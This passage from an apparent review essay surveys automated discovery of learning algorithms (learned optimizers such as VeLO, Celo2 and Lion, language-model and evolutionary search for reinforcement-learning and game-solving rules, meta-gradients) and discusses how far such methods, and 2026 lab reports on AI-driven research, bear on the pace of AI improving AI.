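The LPO result is easy to explain from the code. Let $r$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and let $A$ measure how much better than expected the action turned out. For a good action, PPO's penalty is $A(r-1.2)$ once $r$ exceeds 1.2. One of o3-mini's proposals is $A(\log r - 0.2)^2$ once $r$ exceeds about 1.22. The new rule has almost the same form but is gentler: at $r = 1.5$ and $A = 1$, its penalty is 0.04, compared with 0.3 for PPO. Since PPO already works in many environments,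 a rule this similar probably will too.

Language-model proposal and symbolic distillation both failed badly on the OPEN optimizer without memory. Many of the programs the language model proposed produced errors, even though the prompt explained the inputs. With memory, o3-mini did better by starting from Adam and changing it only slightly.

The proposed optimizers also had an advantage in the transfer tests. Each used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned for the test environment, starting from SGD or Adam, while an evolved optimizer had to produce suitable step sizes on its own. For SGD, the tuned rates ranged from 0.00025 to 1.17, a factor of more than 4,000.

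Goldie and colleagues summarize the costs as follows:

| Method | New experience needed | Meta-training time | Readability | Handles many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | high | slow | bad | best |
| Same-size distillation | none | slow | bad | good |
| Smaller distillation | none | medium | bad | good |
| Symbolic distillation | none | medium to slow | medium | bad |
| Language-model proposal | low | fast | good | medium |

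Distillation needs no new experience only because the original network has already used the necessary experience. A language-model search typically tests only tens of algorithms, so it takes little compute.

Based on these results, they recommend asking a language model for rules with few, easily understood inputs, provided that a good starting algorithm exists and the user can tune hyperparameters in each new environment. They prefer this to symbolic distillation, which rarely improved performance. For rules with many inputs, they recommend a black-box network, followed by same-size distillation if the network has no memory or uses it only over short sequences. Each conclusion rests on one meta-training run per method and rule. Also, o3-mini is a small model from early 2025, so its failure on 20 inputs may not apply to later models.

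The study by Goldie and colleagues does not compare evolution with backpropagated meta-gradients. They used meta-gradients only for LPG, the learned update rule that preceded DiscoRL, and the only alternative they tried there was distillation. They had no hand-designed algorithm for a language model to start from, because LPG's predictions have no preset meaning.

### Evolution against meta-gradients on one rule

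Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had made that comparison. They gave LPG two more inputs, the fraction of training completed and the logarithm of the total training length, so the rule could behave differently in short and long runs. They then meta-trained the same rule in two ways.

The meta-gradient version backpropagated through a short window of agent updates (five in the published settings). The evolutionary version trained each agent to the end and used its final return. It ran both members of each perturbation pair on the same task and recorded only which one did better, so tasks with large rewards could not dominate.

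In randomly generated grid worlds, the meta-gradient rule earned a lower return than the evolved rule at every training length. The meta-gradient rule changed its updates as training progressed, but followed nearly the same schedule however long the run was. The evolved rule kept the policy random for longer when more training remained. On one task with sparse rewards, the evolved rule reached the best score in an eighth of the steps that the original LPG needed.

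This is good evidence against short windows but not against backpropagation itself, because the two versions also had different horizons. A window of five updates assigns little credit to exploration. DiscoRL later achieved strong results with windows of 20 updates and agents at different stages of training.

Evolution also worked with a surprisingly large number of meta-parameters. Goldie and colleagues count about 200,000 weights in LPG's network. Jackson and colleagues trained 512 agents at a time, far too few to estimate the gradient accurately, so the method must have relied on many inaccurate steps whose errors partly cancelled.

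### Lion: evolving an optimizer as a program

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer written as a short program. A program could use 45 mathematical functions and two stored variables per weight, the same number as AdamW. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step it picked two programs at random, made a copy of the better one with one statement inserted, deleted or altered, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

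Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000. A quick check rejected programs with errors and identified those equivalent to earlier ones. Each evaluation trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU. Together, the searches took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of the compute used for VeLO's meta-training, ignoring differences between the chips.

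The program that Chen and colleagues selected contained unnecessary steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. They removed these by hand and called the result Lion:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\bigr), \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t.$$

Here $m$ is the momentum and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, and the gradients determine only the direction. If the momentum is 0.02 and the new gradient is $-0.1$, then $c_t$ is 0.008 and the weight still goes down. If the gradient is $-0.3$ instead, $c_t$ is $-0.012$ and the weight goes up. Lion stores only one running average per weight.

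Good results in the search often failed to carry over to larger models. In half of 50 searches, performance on a validation task about 500 times larger began to fall early, while the search score kept rising. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the original, then tested those that beat the baseline on one 100 times larger.

Lion transferred well after this selection, though its benefit varied:

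| Model and task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average on text-generation tasks | 24.1 | 24.7 |

After training on 300 billion tokens, the language model had the same perplexity with either optimizer. Chen and colleagues consider perplexity more reliable than the small gain on the tasks. Still, Lion remained stable at a size where VeLO had trouble. As with Celo2, users must set Lion's learning rate themselves, and they typically need one three to ten times smaller than AdamW's. Google also adopted Lion for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

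The review *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises Lion's compact, readable rule but cautions that transfer depends on how well the small search tasks represent full-scale training. VeLO had the same problem, although people can inspect and simplify a program like Lion.

### AlphaEvolve and rules for games with hidden information

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, replaces random changes with edits by a language model. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, applied it to algorithms for games such as poker. AlphaEvolve picks a parent algorithm from its population, favouring those with high scores, and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the code. It then runs the new version on four small games and adds it to the population if it is valid.

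The first search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). This algorithm plays a game against itself many times and records its regret for each action, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive regret, so regrets of 3, 1 and $-2$ give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The final strategy is an average over all iterations, and its exploitability measures how much players could gain by deviating from it.

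Gemini could rewrite how counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) accumulates regret, turns it into probabilities and averages the strategies. The result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games and ranked in the top three on the others. The search had not used 14 of the games.

Li and colleagues then removed its components one at a time. Three were essential:

1. The algorithm ignores the first 500 iterations when it averages the strategies. Without this delay, exploitability on the new games was typically about 100 times higher.
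2. It quickly forgets negative regret, keeping only a third to a half of it at each iteration.
3. It anticipates the next regret and raises the result to the power 1.5, which favours the strongest actions. Without the anticipation step, the power alone would change the 75% and 25% above to 84% and 16%.

Removing another component, which tracked how much the regrets fluctuated, raised exploitability about sevenfold on the four search games but by only 7% on the new ones, so its benefit came mostly from overfitting to those four. Li and colleagues built a simpler algorithm from the three essential parts. Its exploitability on the new games was typically about 24% lower than that of VAD-CFR, and compared with the human-designed baselines, it had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games.

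A second search focused on policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly add a strong reply to a growing set of strategies. It also produced a competitive algorithm, but a simpler human-made version again did slightly better on new games.

These findings come from one evolutionary run. The new games include larger versions of the search games, and all are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The 500-iteration delay may also suit the 1,000-iteration runs in these tests better than longer runs. Li and colleagues recommend using language models to propose mechanisms and having people decide which to keep.

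### Evolving complete reinforcement learning rules

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for less familiar algorithms by banning value bootstrapping, actor-critic designs and related standard methods. GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus either rewrote one component of a learning rule or combined two rules, preferably ones whose code differed.

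Each of several subpopulations, called islands, produced 24 new rules per generation for ten generations, or 240 rules per island. Every rule went through 25 training runs, five in each of five environments. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a full search took around 1,200 GPU-hours. The two searches with GPT-5.2 reached scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those with Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47, and the researchers did not analyse the rules Claude produced any further.

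The two best rules both learn to predict the environment and plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the policy to imitate its plans, and DF-CWP-CP backpropagates through the predicted steps. The table compares their returns with those of SAC, a hand-designed algorithm for continuous control, on the five environments that the search had not used. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
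|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.50 | −25.50 | −27.23 | −39.88 |

The new rules did very well on Swimmer and badly on Walker2d. The researchers had tuned the rules' internal constants for each environment, including these five, so the results test whether a rule's form transfers but not whether its constants do. They also scored each training run by its best point, although performance often fell afterwards.

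Adding a value function to CG-FPD lowered its peak scores in all three reported environments, whereas DiscoRL performed worse without one. Not every good rule needs the usual components of reinforcement learning. But planning with a learned model is also an established idea, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe their algorithms as new combinations of known mechanisms.

### What each evaluation tells the outer loop

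A meta-gradient gives much more information per training run than a score does. In the instruction-tuning experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, each outer step gave a derivative for every candidate example. In the Lion search, comparing two programs showed only which one was better, not which line to change.

Program search depends heavily on where it starts and what changes it tries. When Chen and colleagues tested over two million random programs, even the best was much worse than AdamW. When they started from AdamW instead, evolution found better optimizers with 20,000 to 30,000 evaluations per search. Language-model searches can make progress with tens or hundreds of evaluations, but they address different problems, so these counts can't be used to compare efficiency directly. Both the starting program and the language model supply knowledge that the search would otherwise have to get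 from evaluations.

Program search can change the structure of a rule. Gradient descent on the LSTM optimizer adjusts only its weights, so it cannot change how much memory the optimizer keeps for each model weight. Lion's search and simplification removed one of AdamW's two running averages, which saves memory on every later run. The resulting program is also short enough for people to analyse, as Li and colleagues did when they removed the overfitted parts of VAD-CFR. However, some of the formulas that Goldie and colleagues obtained by symbolic distillation are hard to understand because they contain nested functions and unexplained constants.

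*OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off between unrestricted code, which often fails to run, and narrow search spaces, which yield only variants of known optimizers. It proposes a programming language for optimizers that checks the types of variables and operations but still allows different kinds of momentum and matrix updates.

Even a good program usually contains constants that need tuning. Sygkounas and colleagues asked a language model for a plausible range for each constant, then sampled values at random. Meta-gradients could sometimes tune the constants more efficiently than random sampling, if training is smooth enough.

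### Optimization with or without understanding

Gradient descent partly avoids the complexity brake, because it can use a derivative to improve a weight without anyone knowing what the weight does. Random mutation doesn't require that understanding either. It is less obvious whether a search still works without understanding when a language model writes the changes.

Arguably it does, because the search keeps programs according to their scores. AlphaEvolve kept the fluctuation tracking in VAD-CFR because it helped on four games, and people had to discover that it made little difference elsewhere. The proposed programs can also contain careless mistakes. One of o3-mini's versions of OPEN divides each update by a measure of neuron activity plus $10^{-7}$. Wherever the measure is zero, the code multiplies the update by ten million, which may have contributed to the poor results. A search can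 still succeed despite such mistakes if it tests enough programs.

On the other hand, a language model can use what researchers have written about momentum, exploration and planning instead of changing code at random, and it can explain the purpose of each line. That knowledge would account for the small number of trials and the good transfer of rules close to PPO and Adam. These models have some understanding, if understanding means being able to choose a sensible change before testing it.

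This understanding seems strongest where the literature already provides a guide. In Goldie and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini did well with gradients and momentum but badly when it had to combine them with less familiar inputs. The large gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus indicates that the choice of model matters, but two searches with each cannot explain why. A more direct test would be to ask a model to predict which parts of its algorithm will still help on new tasks, then remove those parts one by one to check.

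## What the cases share, and which design decisions gradients can reach

The seven cases differ mainly in how many numbers the outer loop adjusts and how much of a training run it takes into account. VeLO and Celo2 have separate rows in the table because they differ on almost every point.

| Case | What the outer loop tunes | Meta-parameters | Horizon | Gradient estimate | Main failure | Furthest transfer |
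|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate hypergradients | learning rates | 1 to 800 | 1 to 100 steps | product of successive gradients, or backpropagation through a reversed run | rates far too low when the horizon is short | none: each run or task gets its own rates |
| DARTS | operations in a cell | 224 | 1 step | backpropagation, with finite differences for second derivatives | collapse into skip connections | CIFAR-10 to ImageNet |
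| LSTM optimizer | update rule | about 5,000 | 100 steps, in windows of 20 | truncated backpropagation without second derivatives | long runs and new activation functions | new painting style, images with four times as many pixels |
| VeLO | update rule and schedule | over 1 million | up to 200,000 steps | evolution strategies | models above about 500 million weights | small generated tasks to new kinds of network |
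| Celo2 | direction of the update | a few hundred | 100 to 2,000 steps, in segments of 50 | persistent evolution strategies | no clear gain over Muon | 8×8 images to a language model with 1.3 billion weights |
| Self-tuning agents | discount factor, loss weights and similar settings | 2 to 18 | usually 1 update | backpropagation | noise at longer horizons | none: each agent tunes itself |
| DiscoRL | reinforcement learning rule | about 200,000 in its predecessor, LPG | 20 agent updates | backpropagation in a sliding window | weak results with small agents and short runs | Atari to NetHack, Crafter and Sokoban |
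| Metagradient descent | training data | up to about 10 million | hundreds of steps to a whole run | exact backpropagation with replay | infinite or unhelpful gradients in standard training | data weights from a 500-million-parameter model to one with 7 billion |

The counts for VeLO and Celo2 are estimates based on the sizes of their networks. A standard LSTM with 512 units has $4 \times 512^2$ recurrent weights, or about 1.05 million, not counting its input weights.

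Most methods that backpropagate have short horizons. VeLO, which used evolution strategies, has by far the longest horizon, but Moudgil and colleagues estimate that it needed roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Transfer seems to work best when a bad meta-parameter can do only limited damage, as with data weights and Celo2, which does not set its own step size.

### The complexity brake

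In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AI would not surpass human intelligence by 2045, contrary to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the understanding would come too slowly because each new advance in understanding a complicated natural system requires more specialized knowledge than the last, an effect they called the complexity brake.

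Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that the essay did not address the arguments in his 2005 book. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that understanding was unnecessary because scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon's argument depends on copying the brain, which is not how AI has developed since.

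Neural-network training supports a stronger version of the reply, because gradient descent improves weights that nobody understands. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, says that current methods mostly harness the results of a "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a model to predict a very large body of text. The logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. New abilities appeared as it fell, and it was not clear beforehand that they would appear at those values.

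This is a good answer to the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, but it does not settle how fast AI could improve AI. People chose the transformer, the optimizer, the training text and the prediction objective partly from theory and partly by trial and error, which is slow when each trial is a training run.

Whether gradients can speed up a design decision depends on how many advantages of weight training carry over to it. In weight training, the weights are continuous, the loss is smooth enough for gradient descent, one backward pass gives every derivative, and each evaluation takes only a batch of data. The loss must also measure something that people want.

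### A cheap gradient of an expensive function

The instruction-tuning experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, which has 270,679 data counts, shows the advantage of backpropagation. Finite differences would need 270,680 training runs, one with the original counts and one for each changed count. REPLAY, which uses backpropagation, would need about four by its compute formula if training lasts 1,000 steps and the program splits each segment into ten. That is about 68,000 times fewer, not counting the extra work of differentiating each step, and the ratio grows with the number of examples.

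But those four runs supply only one outer step. Ordinary training would have updated the weights 4,000 times in the same number of training steps. If a full run took three months and the replays were done in sequence, one outer step would take at least a year, and ten would take at least a decade. Short fine-tuning runs avoid this problem, so they are a natural use for metagradient descent. For the main training run of a leading model, developers could have moved on to another model before they had the first meta-gradient.

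Researchers can judge a design choice after a few training steps, which introduces short-horizon bias, or judge it on a small model and hope that the result transfers. The second approach still needs many evaluations. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 for 100,000 iterations, each with 50 inner steps on each of eight tasks, for a total of at least 40 million inner steps, or the equivalent of 20,000 runs of the maximum length. The meta-training took only 4.5 GPU-hours because the classifiers being trained were tiny. Hardly anyone could train the 1.3-billion-weight language model on which they later tested Celo2 20,000 times.

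When the outer loop backpropagates, it can therefore compute derivatives with respect to the design for little extra compute, but evaluating each design still takes a lot. Weight training can take many small steps without planning them because both its evaluations and its derivatives take little compute.

### Smoothness as a human contribution

Deep networks used to be harder to train. Residual connections (another name for skip connections) and better initialization made training easier, and Engstrom and colleagues compare their own changes to training routines with these techniques. People found the techniques by working out why training failed. Training did not require them to understand individual weights, but understanding optimization helped.

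The outer loop has the same requirement. Besides the test that compares final weights, Engstrom and colleagues define metasmoothness for the outer loss itself. Let $f(z)$ be the outer loss after training with meta-parameters $z$. For a direction $v$ and a small distance $h$, the measure is

$$S = \frac{\bigl|f(z+2hv) - 2f(z+hv) + f(z)\bigr|}{h^2}.$$

$S$ is the change in slope between two neighbouring intervals, divided by the distance between them. It cannot exceed $\beta$, the bound on how fast the gradient of $f$ changes. A large $S$ therefore proves that the loss is not smooth, but a small $S$ gives little information about other points and directions.

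In the one-weight example with ten training steps and $h = 0.01$, $S$ is about 23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 1,250 at 2.1. A safe outer step is at most $1/\beta$, so it would have to be about 50 times smaller at the second rate. An outer loop can't just use tiny steps to be safe, because each step takes several training runs.

Engstrom and colleagues summarize their method in three steps: express the task as continuous optimization, design a metasmooth training routine, then follow the meta-gradient. Only the last step is gradient descent. An AI agent could search for a smooth routine, since measuring $S$ takes just three runs, but the search would be by trial and error.

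### Sorting the decisions

Engstrom and colleagues mention architecture among the choices that meta-gradients might optimize, but they apply them to data selection, data poisoning and learning-rate schedules. These involve numbers that are continuous or have a natural continuous relaxation, as do most successes in the other cases.

| Design decision | Reach of gradients | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
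| Training data | good, through a weight or count for each example | the pool, the target examples and a smooth training routine |
| Learning rates, penalties and loss weights | good, since they are already continuous | the list of settings, their ranges and a fixed outer loss |
| Update rules | good within a fixed network design | the network, its inputs and the meta-training tasks |
| Choice among known operations | unreliable, through a blend | the operations and the layout of the cell |
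| New architecture families | none shown | the new idea |
| Outer objectives | none without another objective | the measure of success |
| New kinds of environment | none shown | the games, their rules and rewards |
| Program code | no derivative with respect to the text | the starting program and the allowed changes |

"Good" here means only that the relaxation works, not that gradients are the best tool. A sweep is still easier for tuning a single learning rate, and learned update rules, even those with hand-set parts like Celo2's, have not yet shown a consistent advantage on large models.

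Choosing among operations is less reliable because a blend of operations with a low loss can turn into a bad architecture, as with DARTS. DASH chooses only between two kinds of attention, so its blend may be less misleading, but that does not make the method suitable for architecture in general.

Gradient search cannot find a new architecture family unless the search space can already express it. No setting of DARTS's 224 numbers adds attention to its eight operations. Someone would first have to add attention, or smaller operations that can form it, to the search space. A space built from very basic operations could include more new ideas, but it would also include far more networks that do not train, and running a blend of them would take a lot of compute.

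### Objectives, environments and code

Gradients can change the inner loss, as they do in self-tuning agents. The outer loss has to stay fixed, because otherwise the outer loop can make the task trivial, as in the value-estimation example. One could tune the outer loss against a third loss, but someone would still have to choose the third one.

Predicting text can be a very good objective. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it has remained a useful measure from GPT-2 to current models. The same kind of objective served DataRater less well on the cluttered text of C4/noclean. The optimization worked in both cases, but they differed in whether predicting the chosen text helped with what people wanted.

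DiscoRL's environments play a similar role, since its meta-network could not make up for an unsuitable set of problems. Adversarial environment design can vary grid worlds automatically, but people still define what a grid world is. An outer loop could in principle differentiate with respect to a simulator's continuous settings, such as friction, but that would adjust a known environment without inventing a new kind of task.

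Code has no derivative with respect to its text, but there is an indirect way to use gradients. A language model with weights $\phi$ writes program $c$ with probability $\pi_\phi(c)$, which does vary continuously with $\phi$. If $V(c)$ is the program's outer loss, then

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[V(c)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(c)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(c)\bigr].$$

This extends the relaxation that Franceschi and colleagues applied to a choice between two penalties. Suppose a model chooses between two programs with probabilities given by a softmax over two scores. If the probabilities are equal and the programs' losses are 0.3 and 0.5, the derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the scores are $-0.05$ and $+0.05$, so gradient descent makes the better program more likely.

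This estimator makes program search differentiable, but its gradient still comes from one loss per program, so it is much less informative than the gradient used in weight training.

### Optimizers that train themselves

An update rule is one of the few designs that can act directly on the process that produced it, because a learned optimizer that can train neural networks can also train another learned optimizer. In *Tasks, Stability, Architecture, and Compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used a hand-designed optimizer to meta-train a learned one on thousands of tasks, then used the learned one to train new learned optimizers from scratch. Training an optimizer was unlike the meta-training tasks, and they present the result as evidence that the learned optimizer generalizes.

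Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed that dependence in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with a population of optimizers with random weights and used these optimizers to carry out their own meta-training. Population-based training, which favours the members that perform best, steered the process toward better optimizers. Progress was slow at first, then accelerated as the optimizers became better at training themselves.

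This is a real feedback loop, although a narrow one. A simple model shows why acceleration alone does not imply unlimited improvement. Let $q$ be the quality of the optimizer as a fraction of the best that its network can achieve, and suppose that progress depends on both its current quality and the remaining room for improvement:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q\,(1-q).$$

The learned optimizer takes 4.6 units of time to go from 1% to 50% quality and another 4.6 to reach 99%. Growth speeds up in the first half and slows down in the second. If a good hand-designed optimizer with a constant quality of 1 did the training instead, the equation would be $dq/dt = 1-q$ and the learned optimizer would reach 99% in 4.6 units. Self-training from random weights takes twice as long here, but both routes end at the same limit.

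That limit is an assumption of the model, and the experiments do not establish where it lies. But people chose the optimizer's network, the tasks and the way to select members of the population, and the loop adjusted weights within that design. To keep improving beyond what the design allows, the system would need to change the design too, which would again involve the decisions that gradients cannot reach directly.

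### How laboratories automate research in 2026

AI companies are automating these other decisions mainly with agents that write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that build research software, find faults in it, run experiments and monitor training. OpenAI reports that it has met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The post reports no use of meta-gradients.

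Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of model inference a day at public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, and an hour of agent time may produce less than an hour of human time. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown too.

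People still supply much of the direction. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI classified the agents' output by type of research work, using a scheme from the institute Epoch AI. Software for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August all categories had grown, technical help and monitoring runs notably so, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Counting tokens understates planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that implements it. Still, OpenAI says that people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

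Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's six automation levels, which range from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least the next level down, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

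According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, so the company was classifying its own work. A share of tasks also does not translate directly into faster progress. If 26% of the working time disappeared and the rest stayed the same, research would go $1/(1-0.26) = 1.35$ times as fast. If 90% of the work went 2.25 times as fast instead, research would go twice as fast overall.

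METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As thezvi summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the gain came from agents, or which research tasks agents accelerated most.

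As code becomes faster to produce, checking it takes up more of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This resembles the complexity brake, but it limits how fast people can approve changes, not whether an AI can find them. Anthropic could review less, at the risk of missing errors. Replacing the code with a learned update rule would not help reviewers much either, because a network with a million weights is harder to inspect than a short program such as Lion. The rule's developers would have to rely on tests, including some on larger models and longer runs, where VeLO's problems appeared.
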